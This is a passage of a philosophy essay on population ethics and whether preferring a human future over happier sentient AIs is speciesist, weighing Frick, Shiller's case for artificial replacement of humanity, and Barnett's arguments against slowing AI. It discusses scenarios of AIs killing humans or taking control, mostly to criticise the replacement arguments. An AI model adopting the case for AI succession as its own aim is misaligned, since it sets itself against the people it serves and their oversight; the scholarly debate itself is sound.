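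Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, cites the philosopher John Broome as evidence of how strong the intuition is. Broome argued against it for almost fifteen years and admitted that he still felt drawn to it. He also pointed out that when we decide how much to spend on safer roads, we count the good to the people whose lives we save but ignore the good in their descendants' lives, which is usually far greater. This would be an enormous oversight if every possible happy life gave us a reason to create it.

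But the difficulty that Singer raised for Salt also applies to the asymmetry. If possible misery counts against creating someone, it seems that possible happiness should count in favour. Salt replied that we cannot compare existence with non-existence. Frick does not give this reply. He accepts that existence can be good for a person whose life contains more good than bad, even if never existing would not have been worse for her. He therefore has to explain why that good gives us no reason to create her.

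### The non-identity problem

Any explanation also has to deal with the non-identity problem, which Parfit illustrates with a woman who would have a different, happier child if she waited three months before conceiving. Frick notes that almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to have the happier child, but on the prior existence view neither possible child counts.

The problem also affects whole societies. A country's energy or transport policy influences who meets whom and when they have children. After a couple of centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. If only those who will exist regardless count, the suffering and happiness of these people give us no reason to leave them a pleasant planet rather than a barely habitable one. So anyone who defends a human future by ignoring possible beings must ignore the ten billion future humans as well as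 the forty billion AIs. She then can't say, on those humans' account, that it would be better for them to live at 50 than for other humans to live at 10.

She might instead adopt what philosophers call actualism, and count only the beings who exist given the choice we actually make. The AIs' interests count if we build them, but otherwise they have no interests to count. The category-error objection can sound like this rule, but Frick shows why actualism fails as a guide to decisions. Suppose we must create either J, who will be in agony for 25 years, or K, who will be in agony for 50. Under actualism, only the interests of the one we create count, so whichever we create, we should have created the other. The sensible answer is to create J, and to reach it we have to compare what happens to J if J exists with what happens to K if K exists.

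The category-error objection can withstand this example if its defender distinguishes two claims. The first, that a being who never exists is never the victim of our decision, is still true of K if we create J. The second, that we should ignore what possible beings' lives would be like, is false. We can accept that we must compare possible lives without being committed to creating any of them. As McMahan noted, the woman who should wait is only choosing which child to have.

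### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick's account, which he also published as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), is the most developed attempt to respect both intuitions. He thinks philosophers have gone wrong by treating well-being as something to promote, meaning that we should bring about as much of it as possible. If that were right, making an existing person happier and creating another happy person would be two ways of achieving the same goal. Frick denies that we treat other values like this. For example, we have reason to treat people justly, but no reason to create more people so that there can be more just relationships.

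He illustrates the alternative with promises. If I know that I won't be able to walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason not to promise to do it. But being able to keep the promise gives me no reason to make it. Similarly, a climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Everest, but having one is not in itself a reason to go.

Frick holds that people's well-being matters because people matter, and that a person can matter in this way only if she exists at some time. "S is not happy" is true both when S is sad and when S never exists, but only in the first case is there someone for whose sake we should regret it. He concludes that our reasons to benefit someone are conditional on her existence.

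This seems to explain why we have no reason to create happy people, but it makes the other half of the asymmetry harder. If all our reasons concerning a person depend on her existence, how can we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable? Frick's solution depends on where we put the condition. He holds that we have a moral reason to make the following conditional true:

*If I create a new person, her life is at least worth living.*

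Suppose we have a reason to ensure that, if we create a person, her life is good. We can do this by creating nobody or by creating someone and giving her a good life. If an incurable disease would make a good life impossible for her, we have a reason not to create her. If she already exists, we have a reason to give her a good life. If she doesn't exist but could have a good life, we satisfy the requirement even if we never create her. It would not be enough to say that *if I create a person, I then have a reason to make her life good*, because that reason would arise only after the miserable person existed.

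To address the non-identity problem, Frick adds that if we are going to create one of two possible people, we have a reason to choose the one whose life will go better. This is not a reason to create either of them rather than nobody.

Frick writes about people, but his argument doesn't depend on their being human. He bases a person's moral status on her having a good of her own and being able to have reasons and choose ends, and he says that his argument would work with other accounts of moral status. We can apply it to any AI whose life could go well or badly for it. Applied this way, it gives the category-error objection the support it needs. On Frick's account, we have strong reasons to treat sentient AIs well and not to create ones that will suffer, but these don't give us a reason to create happy ones. Someone who accepts the account can therefore decline to create happy AIs without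 denying that their happiness would matter.

Frick's account also gives us no reason to create the ten billion happy humans for their own sake, though he argues separately that we can have other reasons to care about humanity's survival. And his rule for choosing between possible people could sometimes favour machines. Suppose we are going to create one new being, either a human with a welfare level of 50 or an AI with a level of 60, and everything else is equal. By Frick's rule, we have a reason to create the AI. If the AI were impossible, there would be no objection to creating the human. So the invention of happier machines could give us a reason not to create humans whom it would have been fine to create before, although other considerations might outweigh that reason. A supporter of a human future can reply that everything else is rarely equal, since people want children of their own,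 and that we seldom have to choose between the two.

The promise analogy is also questionable, because a happy life is good for the person who lives it, while a promise is usually worth making only because of what it does for people who exist independently of it. Someone who thinks the good of a happy life gives us a reason to create the person who would live it won't be persuaded by a comparison with promises. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick treats two distinctions as one when he contrasts reasons to bring about good states of affairs with reasons that concern individuals. This is a serious worry, because we could agree that happiness matters only for the sake of the people who have it and still think we have a reason to create people whose lives will be good for them, and Frick needs a further argument to rule that out.

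Even so, Bykvist and Campbell (2025), who criticise his account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider it more plausible than earlier ones. Rival accounts also aim to keep the asymmetry and solve the non-identity problem. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes reasons that can require us to act from reasons that can only make an act permissible. In Pummer's view, the suffering in a possible life is a requiring reason against creating it, while the happiness is only a permitting reason in favour. We may therefore have children even though every life contains some suffering, but we are not required to. On a view like this, it could be permissible either to create happy AIs that sometimes suffer or not to create them.

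### How people judge the creation of happy lives

Defenders of the asymmetry often say that it is common sense. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested this claim in *Population ethical intuitions*, as part of nine online experiments with 5,776 participants recruited in the United States.

In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of one million inhabitants whose lives were exactly neutral, and then adding one more person. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding someone with the best happiness imaginable and 3.08 for adding someone with the worst suffering imaginable. If people thought creating happy people was neutral, the first rating should have been close to 4. Both ratings were about one point from 4, and the difference between those distances was not statistically significant.

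Caviola and colleagues repeated the test with another 369 people, each of whom judged only a happy or only an unhappy addition. This time the world began either empty or with ten billion neutral inhabitants:

| Starting world | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Again, people thought that adding someone happy made the world better, by about as much as adding someone unhappy made it worse. Fewer than 2% said that the question made no sense or that they didn't know the answer.

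Participants did not consistently follow the total view either. When 427 people compared happy civilisations with the same total happiness, such as 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 people at 40, they clearly preferred the smaller and happier one. In another experiment, 213 people compared a thousand people at 100 with larger populations. On average, they preferred 100,000 people at 90, were roughly indifferent between the thousand and 100,000 people at 70, and preferred the thousand to a larger group at 50, even one of a billion. Someone with these intuitions could choose H over A because H's inhabitants are happier on average, regardless of what they are made of.

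Some of the answers are hard to defend. In one experiment, 245 people compared a population of a thousand people in the worst possible misery, at −100, with one that had the same thousand plus another thousand at −90. They tended to prefer the second, which has a slightly better average but nearly twice as much suffering. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms whether adding unhappy people was good or bad, participants said it was bad, even if the new people were less unhappy than the rest. Across the happy and unhappy versions of these last two experiments, asking people to reflect rather than follow their first reaction moved their answers somewhat towards the total view. This is slight evidence for the total view, but people who had thought harder were still often far from accepting it.

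These results count against the claim that most people see creating happy lives as neutral. They are less of a problem for Frick's view, because participants judged which world was better, not what anyone had a reason to do. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people might consider creating a happy person good but not required. They also describe a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears that came closer to asking about reasons. Participants read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that both a future full of suffering and a future full of happiness would be relevant to the decision, while only 15% thought that only the suffering would be. This is more of a problem for the asymmetry, though people can think happiness is relevant without thinking it creates a duty.

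People's answers may also depend on the options they are given. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, a commissioned review of the experiments, Stijn Bruers expresses only weak confidence in the finding about neutrality and the asymmetry, because people might support the asymmetry more strongly if it helped them avoid the repugnant conclusion.

All the beings in these experiments were people. Researchers could repeat the first one with a sentient machine as the newcomer, and include only participants who accepted that its happiness was real and as great as a human's. If the happy machine got a much lower rating than the happy human, that would suggest people discount a machine's welfare when they judge which futures are better.

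## Two arguments for replacement and the premises that carry them

Two writers have developed the charge of speciesism much further than Page did in his quarrel with Musk. Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should make way for artificial beings with better lives. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not want AIs to replace us, but he thinks a common case for slowing AI down makes sense only if we value the human species for its own sake. Both arguments need a premise about how to compare futures with different inhabitants, and rejecting speciesism does not supply one.

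### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller's 2017 article in *Bioethics* starts from two assumptions about artificial minds. One is that we will be able to make them like natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish, so that they could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. The other is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so our bodies wear out, we want things we can't have, and we are often cruel to each other. Artificial beings could be wise, caring, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

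He defends machine consciousness only briefly, in a footnote. If neurons control everything we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, we should be able to build machines that act as we do through similar processes. We would then have the same kind of reason to think that they have experiences as we have with other animals. Many people will doubt this, but granting it makes it easier to see what the rest of the argument needs. In outline, the argument is:

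1. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
2. We should make future generations much better off if we can do it at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, even if this changes who they are.
3. The land, energy, materials and effort that sustain humans would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial beings.
4. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.
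5. Therefore we should bring about humanity's extinction and give its resources to artificial beings.

Shiller calls premise 2 the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Premise 3 makes this an argument for extinction. Without it, the prospect of happy machines would be a reason to build them but not to stop having children. Suppose a human needs 10 units of resources and has a lifetime welfare of 50, while an AI needs 1 unit and has a welfare of 80. The resources for one more human could then support ten AIs, with a total welfare of 800. If resources were unlimited, we could create the human as well as the AIs.

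The argument does not depend on the total view. Shiller assumes that artificial lives would be better and need fewer resources, so the average view also favours them, as does the critical-level view if the critical level is below 80. The prior existence view does not, because these beings will exist only if we create them.

In the extinction he proposes, each generation might have fewer children than the last, or a whole generation might have artificial children instead. He rules out forcing extinction on living people against their wishes, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. He says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial children for company. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do any of this. People may have a right to choose what kind of children to have, and we might do nothing wrong by carrying on as we are.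 He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

With these limits, Shiller's proposal might never lead to extinction. If 1% of people went on having enough children to replace themselves, and their descendants did the same, there would still be about eighty million humans. Unless nearly everyone agreed to stop having children, following his advice within these limits would leave humans sharing the planet with AIs.

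Premise 4 is also open to doubt, because "comparatively low cost" could mean two things. If it means a small loss for the people affected, the premise is false for anyone who badly wants children or grandchildren. If it means a loss that is small relative to the benefit, almost any sacrifice qualifies once there are enough happy AIs. Shiller seems to have the first meaning in mind when he says that humanity would have to be able to die out in relative comfort. But he also argues that a lasting utopia would strengthen our reasons for replacement, because its benefits would accumulate over generations. The more weight those benefits get, the more living people could lose while the cost still counted as comparatively low.

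### From not harming to benefiting

Shiller supports the Future Beneficence Principle by comparing it with the more widely accepted Future Nonmaleficence Principle, under which we should not improve our own well-being in ways that do far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice changes who they are. It would be wrong, for example, to keep warming the planet for our own economic gain and excuse ourselves by saying that the people who suffer would otherwise never have been born. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this principle has no good reason to reject the Future Beneficence Principle.

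The two principles are hard to separate. Suppose a careful energy policy would leave us with a welfare of 50 and the people of 2200 with 60, while a wasteful policy would leave us with 52 and a different set of people in 2200 with 20. The principle against harming forbids us to change our present policy if it is the careful one, and the principle of benefiting requires us to change it if it is the wasteful one, even though we are comparing the same two futures in both cases. We also cannot say that the wasteful policy makes anyone in 2200 worse off, because of the non-identity problem. Shiller concludes that a duty not to lower future well-being must really be a duty not to choose the lower level, which amounts to a duty to choose the higher one.

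He considers the reply that we may leave the future on its present course but must not make it worse. He answers that when the future depends so heavily on our choices, it may have no present course to compare against. This is a fair answer, since people might disagree about whether history is heading for more human generations or for a world run by machines.

But we can explain what is wrong with the wasteful policy without a duty to choose the best future. Suppose we owe it to whoever comes after us to leave them able to live well, say with a welfare of at least 40. The wasteful policy then wrongs the people of 2200 whatever our present policy is. We could choose either humans at 50 or AIs at 80 without breaking this duty, because both are above 40. Someone who holds this view can accept Shiller's verdict about the climate without accepting a duty to replace humanity.

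This view conflicts with a common judgment about Parfit's example of the woman who should wait three months to conceive. Her child's life would be worth living either way. If that life would be above the threshold, the view implies that she has no duty to wait, but most people think she ought to. We could add a reason to prefer the happier of two possible children, as Frick does, but that would move us part of the way back to Shiller's position. The woman who waits only delays having a child of her own by three months, though, while replacement would require her to give up having human children altogether.

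Shiller also defends the step by pointing out that most policies with large effects on the future do some good and some harm. If we had special reasons not to harm future people and none to benefit them, we might have to reject policies that were very good overall. He concludes that we must give some weight to improving future lives. I agree, but benefits could count in the way Pummer suggests, by making an act permissible without making it required. A government would then be permitted to build a railway that does much good and a little harm to people two centuries from now, but would have no duty to build every railway that would make them happier.

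So the step from not harming to benefiting is plausible, but we don't have to accept it. Shiller lists the view that we owe little to future generations as a natural place to disagree with him, and calls it extreme. But someone can think we owe them good lives, though not the best possible ones, without holding that view.

### Choosing the best child

Shiller finds another model for his argument in procreative beneficence, a principle the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. It holds that, of the children we could have, we should select one we expect to have a life at least as good as any of the others. Savulescu was thinking of medical choices in ordinary reproduction, such as which embryo to implant. Shiller extends the principle to the choice between a human child and an artificial one. If the artificial child would have a better life, the principle seems to favour having it,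 and Shiller says in a note that it could largely take the place of his own principle.

Savulescu's principle applies to people who are going to have a child and can choose which one. It is easier to accept than the total view because it doesn't require believing that happy lives are worth creating for their own sake. Bostrom's principles for creating artificial minds include a similar one, so a person could accept the argument up to this point while rejecting any general duty to create happy beings.

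The difficulty is that the argument treats an AI as one of the children a couple could have. Suppose a couple can conceive a healthy child, and a clinic offers them a stranger's embryo that would probably become an even happier child. If the principle covers every child they could bring up, it gives them a reason to take the embryo. Most people would think the couple's wish for a child of their own is a good enough reason to decline. If it is, the same wish can justify having a human child instead of building an AI. Shiller is right that what a child is made of should not by itself decide the matter, but parents who want a child of their own have a different reason for their choice.

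### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

Shiller replies to three objections, each of which looks for some value in humanity that would be lost with it.

The first objection is that our imperfections give our lives depth. He agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. But we don't consider ourselves lucky to be prone to cancer, and we don't teach children to handle money badly so that they will later appreciate financial stability. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right mixture of faults. If some are valuable, we could give artificial beings those and omit the rest. We could even design them to look for love and usually fail. This defeats the objection if the designers know which hardships improve a life, but they would also have to be willing to inflict them on purpose.

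The second objection is that we could improve ourselves instead. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that were never designed for repair. Advanced AI makes this prediction less certain. Barnett, for example, expects AI to speed up medicine so much that it might cure ageing. But Shiller also argues that even perfected humans would need food, space and property, so the same resources would support many more artificial beings. His reply therefore depends on the premise about resources and on the view that we have reason to create the larger number of good lives.

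The third objection is that we should preserve humanity as we preserve gorillas and blue whales, for the variety they add to the world, and not replace it with beings that have better lives. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than people, who share much the same bodies, minds and goals. He also says that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural variety, and that a thriving artificial population might need only part of the Earth, leaving the rest to nature. This fits badly with a footnote in which he says the case for eradicating all animal life on Earth is about as plausible as the case for replacing humans, because wild animals suffer so much and artificial beings could use the resources.

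He also suggests that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just for variety. But it is hard to say who would be treated unfairly. Earlier in the article he accepts that if our choice gives someone a life worth living, they have benefited from it. So a human child with a good life could not complain that an AI would have been happier in her place.

Finally, Shiller allows that we might keep small communities of humans. If a species is valuable in itself, he says, a token number of members is probably enough to preserve that value. Shulman and Bostrom similarly proposed reserving 0.01% of a vast future for humans, but as a compromise with people who want it, whereas Shiller's reason is to preserve variety.

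Other writers think that no gain could justify the loss. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them from extinction. They would create artificial successors only as insurance, in case humanity could not be saved. The features they name are species-neutral, since an AI might also have them. They disagree with Shiller about whether something with that value can be traded for more of it. *Eigenism* (2026) describes the same appeal to efficient use of resources as a "temptation" and counters it by giving most moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a community. This could leave a lonely or unproductive person with very little moral weight.

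### Where species bias enters Shiller's argument

Shiller appeals to the irrelevance of species at two points. When he extends procreative beneficence to AIs, he says it makes no moral difference that they are made of silicon and not born in the usual way. This is premise 2 of the transfer argument. The premise rules out dismissing AIs' happiness because of what they are, but it does not give us a duty to create that happiness.

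He makes the other appeal to explain why people resist his conclusion. He says our attachment to our own species shows in both our lack of concern for other animals and our revulsion at the idea of replacement. At the end of the article, he compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race, and asks readers to set such biases aside. He may be right about some readers. But people can be biased towards a true belief, and we can test how much of the resistance depends on species.

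Suppose scientists discover that the people of one island, for genetic reasons, are far happier than everyone else and need a tenth of the resources. If the rest of us stopped having children, the islanders' descendants could eventually fill the Earth with happier lives. By Shiller's principle, this would be the good and decent thing for us to do, as long as it did not require too great a sacrifice. Most people would reject that conclusion as firmly as they reject Shiller's, even though everyone involved is human. Some might do so out of prejudice against the islanders, but a person could also refuse because she thinks nobody has to give up having children so that happier people can exist. Her refusal passes the label-swapping test, because she would give the same answer if the islanders were machines, or if machines ruled the Earth and had just invented happier humans.

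Shiller says his argument can be read as a reductio, meaning that someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can treat that as evidence against one of the premises. The island case suggests that the premise to doubt is the Future Beneficence Principle.

### Barnett's asteroid

Barnett is arguing with people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. Many of them want to delay advanced AI for the sake of safety, and they often rely on Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimated that if humanity survives and settles space, there could be far more than 10²³ future human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction even slightly would then do more expected good than saving billions of lives through faster technological progress. If delaying AI makes extinction a little less likely, the delay seems justified almost regardless of the benefits lost by waiting.

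In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) replies that this reasoning suits an asteroid better than AI. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone and prevent complex life from ever spreading through the universe. AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, and might build a civilisation that spread as far as ours would have. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but he thinks it would not be an astronomical one.

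He had made the connection with speciesism two years earlier. In a February 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he observed that total utilitarianism has no built-in preference for humans and generally favours large populations. AI could supply very large ones, so speeding up AI might be right on this theory. He asked why so few effective altruists had drawn this conclusion. One of his guesses was that they implicitly accept human supremacism, which would be odd in a movement that often regards Singer as a founder. In a longer version of the argument, he says the standard case for delay rests on a speciesist wish to preserve humanity as a category, whatever happens to the individuals in it.

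The argument is aimed at people who accept an impartial total view, and it has force against them. Someone who counts all welfare equally and calls human extinction an astronomical loss has to explain why an AI civilisation would not make up for it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett compares three moral perspectives, beginning with total utilitarianism. He finds that a long delay in AI development is clearly good from only one of them, a perspective he does not find compelling.

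But most people do not hold the total view. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied on the Barnett thread that relatively few effective altruists are strict hedonistic utilitarians, and that this roughly explains why more of them don't want to accelerate AI. A person can oppose replacement because it would violate people's rights, or because they hold the average view and expect AI lives to be worse. Neither reason is speciesist or utilitarian in Barnett's sense. So people who favor delay are not necessarily biased toward their own species, even if total utilitarianism doesn't support delay.

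Even on the total view, the argument works only if the two civilisations would be worth almost exactly the same. With 10²³ lives at stake, an AI civilisation worth one trillionth less than a human one would fall short by the equivalent of a hundred billion lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. If it were worth one trillionth more, replacement would be better by the same amount. Barnett says we don't know which civilisation would be better, and so should suspend judgment. But someone who maximises expected welfare has to weigh the possibility that AIs feel nothing against the possibility that they are super-beneficiaries, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out almost exactly.

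Barnett's 2026 essay gives a better reason to set the distant future aside: nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. We do not accept a terrible war now because someone has calculated that its benefits in a billion years will outweigh the harm, and he thinks we should treat AI policy the same way. If he is right, people who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future are overconfident about their predictions, which is a different fault from speciesism. People who want to accelerate AI to bring about a happier machine civilisation would be overconfident too.

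Charlie Guthmann, commenting on the essay, pointed out that even the asteroid might be a case of replacement, because aliens, if they exist, could eventually fill the space humanity left empty. Few people would worry less about the asteroid for this reason, though that may be because they doubt that aliens exist.

### Replacement by our own children

Barnett also compares replacement by AIs with the way each human generation replaces the last. Every generation grows old and dies, its members' individual values and plans disappear with them, and people who did not exist before take over the world it once controlled. He argues that the same thing happens when AIs take over from humans, except that the newcomers are not human. He considers both processes harmful, since he counts death from old age as a great loss too.

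The comparison suits Shiller's gradual decline much better than a violent takeover. Nobody has to lose any years of life if people have fewer children and die of old age while AIs multiply, but if AIs kill everyone, a thirty-year-old loses decades that they would have had under ordinary generational change. Barnett accepts this, and has said repeatedly that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened. His claim is about what is lost beyond those deaths, and he treats future humans and future AIs alike when assessing that loss. The category-error objection is consistent with his view in one respect, since unborn humans and unbuilt AIs equally have no interests to discount.

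His critics reply that children usually carry on much of what their parents care about. They inherit their parents' genes, grow up in their culture, and often finish what they started. The critics add that we have obligations to the next generation, inherited from the past like a trustee's, and that giving its place to AIs might break those obligations. Barnett answers that AIs learn from human writing and will probably share many of our moral and social ideas. This may make the first AIs more like our descendants than an alien would be, but we still don't know how much of that inheritance would survive after AIs had designed many generations of successors.

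One critic argued that the concern cannot be about species, because many people who fear AI would welcome a future full of digital copies of human minds. Barnett replied that these people are just using a wider idea of species, which includes faithful copies of biologically evolved beings. But that is far from the usual meaning of "species". These people may want to preserve a way of thinking and feeling, which an AI with no human ancestor could in principle have.

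### Whether an AI civilisation would be as good

The most direct reply to Barnett is that AI lives might be worth much less than human lives, or nothing. Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society with nobody to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry is confused because it assumes, without justification, that biological tissue has some special quality that even highly intelligent computers will lack. He points out that sophisticated AIs would be conscious on many theories of the mind.

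That works as a reply to people who believe that only living tissue can feel, but not to someone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, and that engineers may build very capable systems organised in the wrong way. She would say the same of a biological robot grown in a vat. Barnett allows that her argument could justify delay on utilitarian grounds, but he says that effective altruists have rarely made it in any detail. She can meet that complaint by making the argument in detail herself.

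Another reply is that AIs might have worse values than humans. Barnett asks by whose standard, since people disagree, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to show how partial the phrase can sound. He adds on the Barnett thread that humans are a low standard to beat, because they are responsible for factory farming. AIs could be even more callous or they could be kinder. Factory farming is an uncomfortable fact for anyone who opposes speciesism and assumes that a human future would be good for animals. It is also a reason to be wary of AIs that learn their values from us.

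A person can worry that AIs will have bad values without caring about species. If she expects AIs to be indifferent to suffering, she can oppose handing them the future for the same reason she would oppose handing it to a cruel human dynasty. Emre Kaplan argued similarly in reply to Barnett that, because the change would probably be irreversible, it is worth taking time to learn how to get a very good outcome. He said a 2% better chance of utopia matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner, and he made his case without mentioning humans. Barnett answered that the same reasoning would have delayed the Industrial Revolution, and in later exchanges he added that people might waste the extra time or use it to entrench their own dominance. These are serious objections, but they concern what delay would achieve, and Kaplan could be wrong about that without being prejudiced against machines.

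### What living people want

Some of Barnett's critics appeal to the wishes of people who already exist rather than comparing the two civilisations. Most of these people strongly want humanity to continue and have no similar wish for AIs to come into being. One critic gives the example of a couple deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot will suffer by never existing, but the couple want the baby, and that is a reason to have it. Likewise, human extinction would be bad because we don't want it, and AIs that nobody has built have no wishes to weigh against ours.

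This reply fits the prior existence view, and it counts the wishes of humans and AIs in the same way. If a world of sentient machines wanted more machines and no humans, their wishes would count too. Another critic pointed out that the reply doesn't let us ignore AIs. If we create them, their frustrated wishes will be real, so we need to know whether a future with AIs would leave more wishes frustrated than one without them.

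Barnett has two answers. The first is that living people want many things besides the survival of humanity, including their own survival. He supposes that AI has a 2% chance of causing our extinction, and that a ten-year pause would halve it. If about 68 million people die each year, and AI could have saved them, then 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause. The pause would reduce each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by only one percentage point, which would prevent about 82 million expected deaths. For people alive now, the pause seems to do more harm than good.

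The result depends on the figures. If AI would eventually prevent only one in ten of those deaths, the pause would lead to 68 million deaths but prevent more than that. The case for a pause is also stronger if it would reduce the risk by more. One of Barnett's opponents accepted that, if future lives counted for nothing, a pause would be a mistake if it cut the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected it to cut the risk by more. Barnett says a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it made extinction ten percentage points less likely. He and his critics agree in this argument that living people matter, but disagree about how dangerous AI is and what a pause would do.

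His second answer is that people's wish for humanity to survive is weaker than they think. If they cared more about it than about themselves, they would save most of their income for future generations, and they don't. The critic who gave the example of the couple replied that this is poor evidence, because one person's savings make almost no difference to whether humanity survives, so people could want it very much and still not save for it.

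Barnett also asks us to compare two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a hundred more years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans take their place. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right, but this shows only that people would not accept torment and early death to keep humanity going. To find out how much they care about its survival, we would have to give them the hundred good years in both futures and vary only who comes afterwards. Many people might then choose the humans, and Barnett could not explain that choice by a wish for longer or better lives of their own.

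## Whether a preference can be prejudiced when nobody is passed over

Suppose people who could count on a hundred good years still wanted humans to come after them rather than equally happy machines. According to the category-error objection, this preference could not be speciesist, because beings who never exist have no interests for anyone to discount. The best answer is that, by the same reasoning, someone most of us would call a racist would not be one.

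### The single-race planner

Suppose the last generation on Earth has decided to have no children. Humanity's future depends on a ship that will carry frozen embryos to another planet, where automatic nurseries will raise them. One man chooses the embryos. He has healthy ones of every race, and nothing suggests that children of one race would have better lives than the others. He loads embryos of only one race because he wants all future people to belong to it. Nobody else minds which embryos travel, he never tells anyone what he did, and everyone on Earth lives the same life they would have lived otherwise.

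His choice doesn't violate equal consideration, because it affects nobody alive, and the people of other races who might have lived on the new planet have no interests for him to neglect. Many people would still call his preference racist. If they are right, a preference about who comes to exist can be prejudiced even though it harms nobody.

Their complaint cannot be about the outcome alone. Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, points out that the duty to have the child with the best prospects would lead parents in a racist society to choose light skin, to spare their children the effects of racism. He means this as an objection to the duty, but the parents he describes might hate racism. He also notes that, racism aside, the duty would favour fair skin near the poles and dark skin near the equator, because sunlight differs. Suppose a planner chose only dark-skinned embryos because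 the new planet had strong sun. He would also produce a population of one colour, but we would think him sensible, so it is the original planner's reason that troubles us.

Räsänen, Bengtson and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Take on Procreative Justice*, mention a simpler case, in which someone whose children would all be Black decides to have none because of racist bias. This decision also seems prejudiced, and it is closer to refusing to build sentient machines, since no other child takes the place of the one who is never born.

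### The colonists

Scott Alexander's comparison in *Should The Future Be Human?* supports the opposite view. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American a racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

The two cases differ in what each man wants. The Native American is resisting people who would take his life, his land and his children's future, and he would resist the French or a neighbouring nation for the same reasons. If Native Americans sailed to England and started killing the inhabitants, the English would also be entitled to resist. The planner faces no threat, and his wish about who will exist is only about their race.

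We can check this by giving the Native American a wish like the planner's. Suppose the colonists never come, and he learns that one of two peoples will settle an empty island on the far side of the world in five hundred years. He hopes it won't be people of English descent, because he thinks the English are a lower kind of human. This wish has nothing to do with defending himself, and it looks as bad as the planner's.

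Colonists killed people, took their land and ruled over the survivors, so Alexander's comparison suits three of the four things people mean by replacement: AIs killing humans, AIs coming to own nearly everything, and AIs taking control. It fits the last two only if humans have not freely agreed to them. The planner's choice resembles the fourth, in which humans have fewer and fewer children and AIs live on after them. Someone who cites the colonists to defend a preference for humans in a peaceful decline is therefore relying on the wrong case, as is someone who compares people to racists for not wanting AIs to kill them.

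The planner also wants more than many supporters of a human future do, because he wants everyone to be of one race. A Native American who hopes there will still be Native Americans in five hundred years, living among other peoples, excludes nobody. Similarly, a person can hope that some humans will exist in the distant future without wanting a future with no machines.

### "North American values"

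Replacing "human values" with "North American values," as Barnett does, can be a quick test for the planner's attitude in arguments about AI. "The world will be worse if other people run it, because they won't share North American values" sounds like something we would be embarrassed to hear.

But suppose the speaker is a Native American in 1620, watching an English ship arrive, and the phrase is "Native American values". His worry that the newcomers will not share those values is reasonable and does not sound bigoted. The argument has the same form in both cases, so our reaction must come partly from what we know about who is threatening whom. Barnett's test works best when nobody risks losing anything.

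The phrase "human values" can also be shorthand for a list of values. If a woman means by it that people should care about suffering, keep their promises and enjoy music, she can name those things instead, and Barnett's substitution no longer applies because the word "human" is gone. A Canadian and a Kenyan already share most of what is on her list, whereas an AI might share none of it, so her worry about AIs is much more serious than a North American's worry about the rest of the world. But if she would still object to AIs that cared about everything on the list, then the word "human" did matter to her, and she has the kind of preference Barnett's substitution is meant to reveal.

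One of Barnett's critics answered that we have to judge the future by our own values because we have no others. That is true, but the planner also has only their own values to judge by, so this cannot show that a preference is unprejudiced.

### What is wrong with the planner's preference

Chappell observes in *What animal rights advocates get wrong* that doctors sometimes treat races differently without doing anything wrong. So we can't object to the planner's preference just by saying that he treats races differently; we need to say what makes his preference worse.

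Most philosophers of discrimination think it requires a victim. Under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, an act is discriminatory only if it disadvantages someone because of a trait that person has. The planner disadvantages nobody, so by this definition he does not discriminate.

Harm-based accounts lead to the same result. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen developed the best-known one, which holds that wrongful discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) bases this account on welfare, priority for the worse off, and what people deserve. None of these counts against the planner, because the settlers will live as well as any others would have, and no one is worse off or gets less than they deserve.

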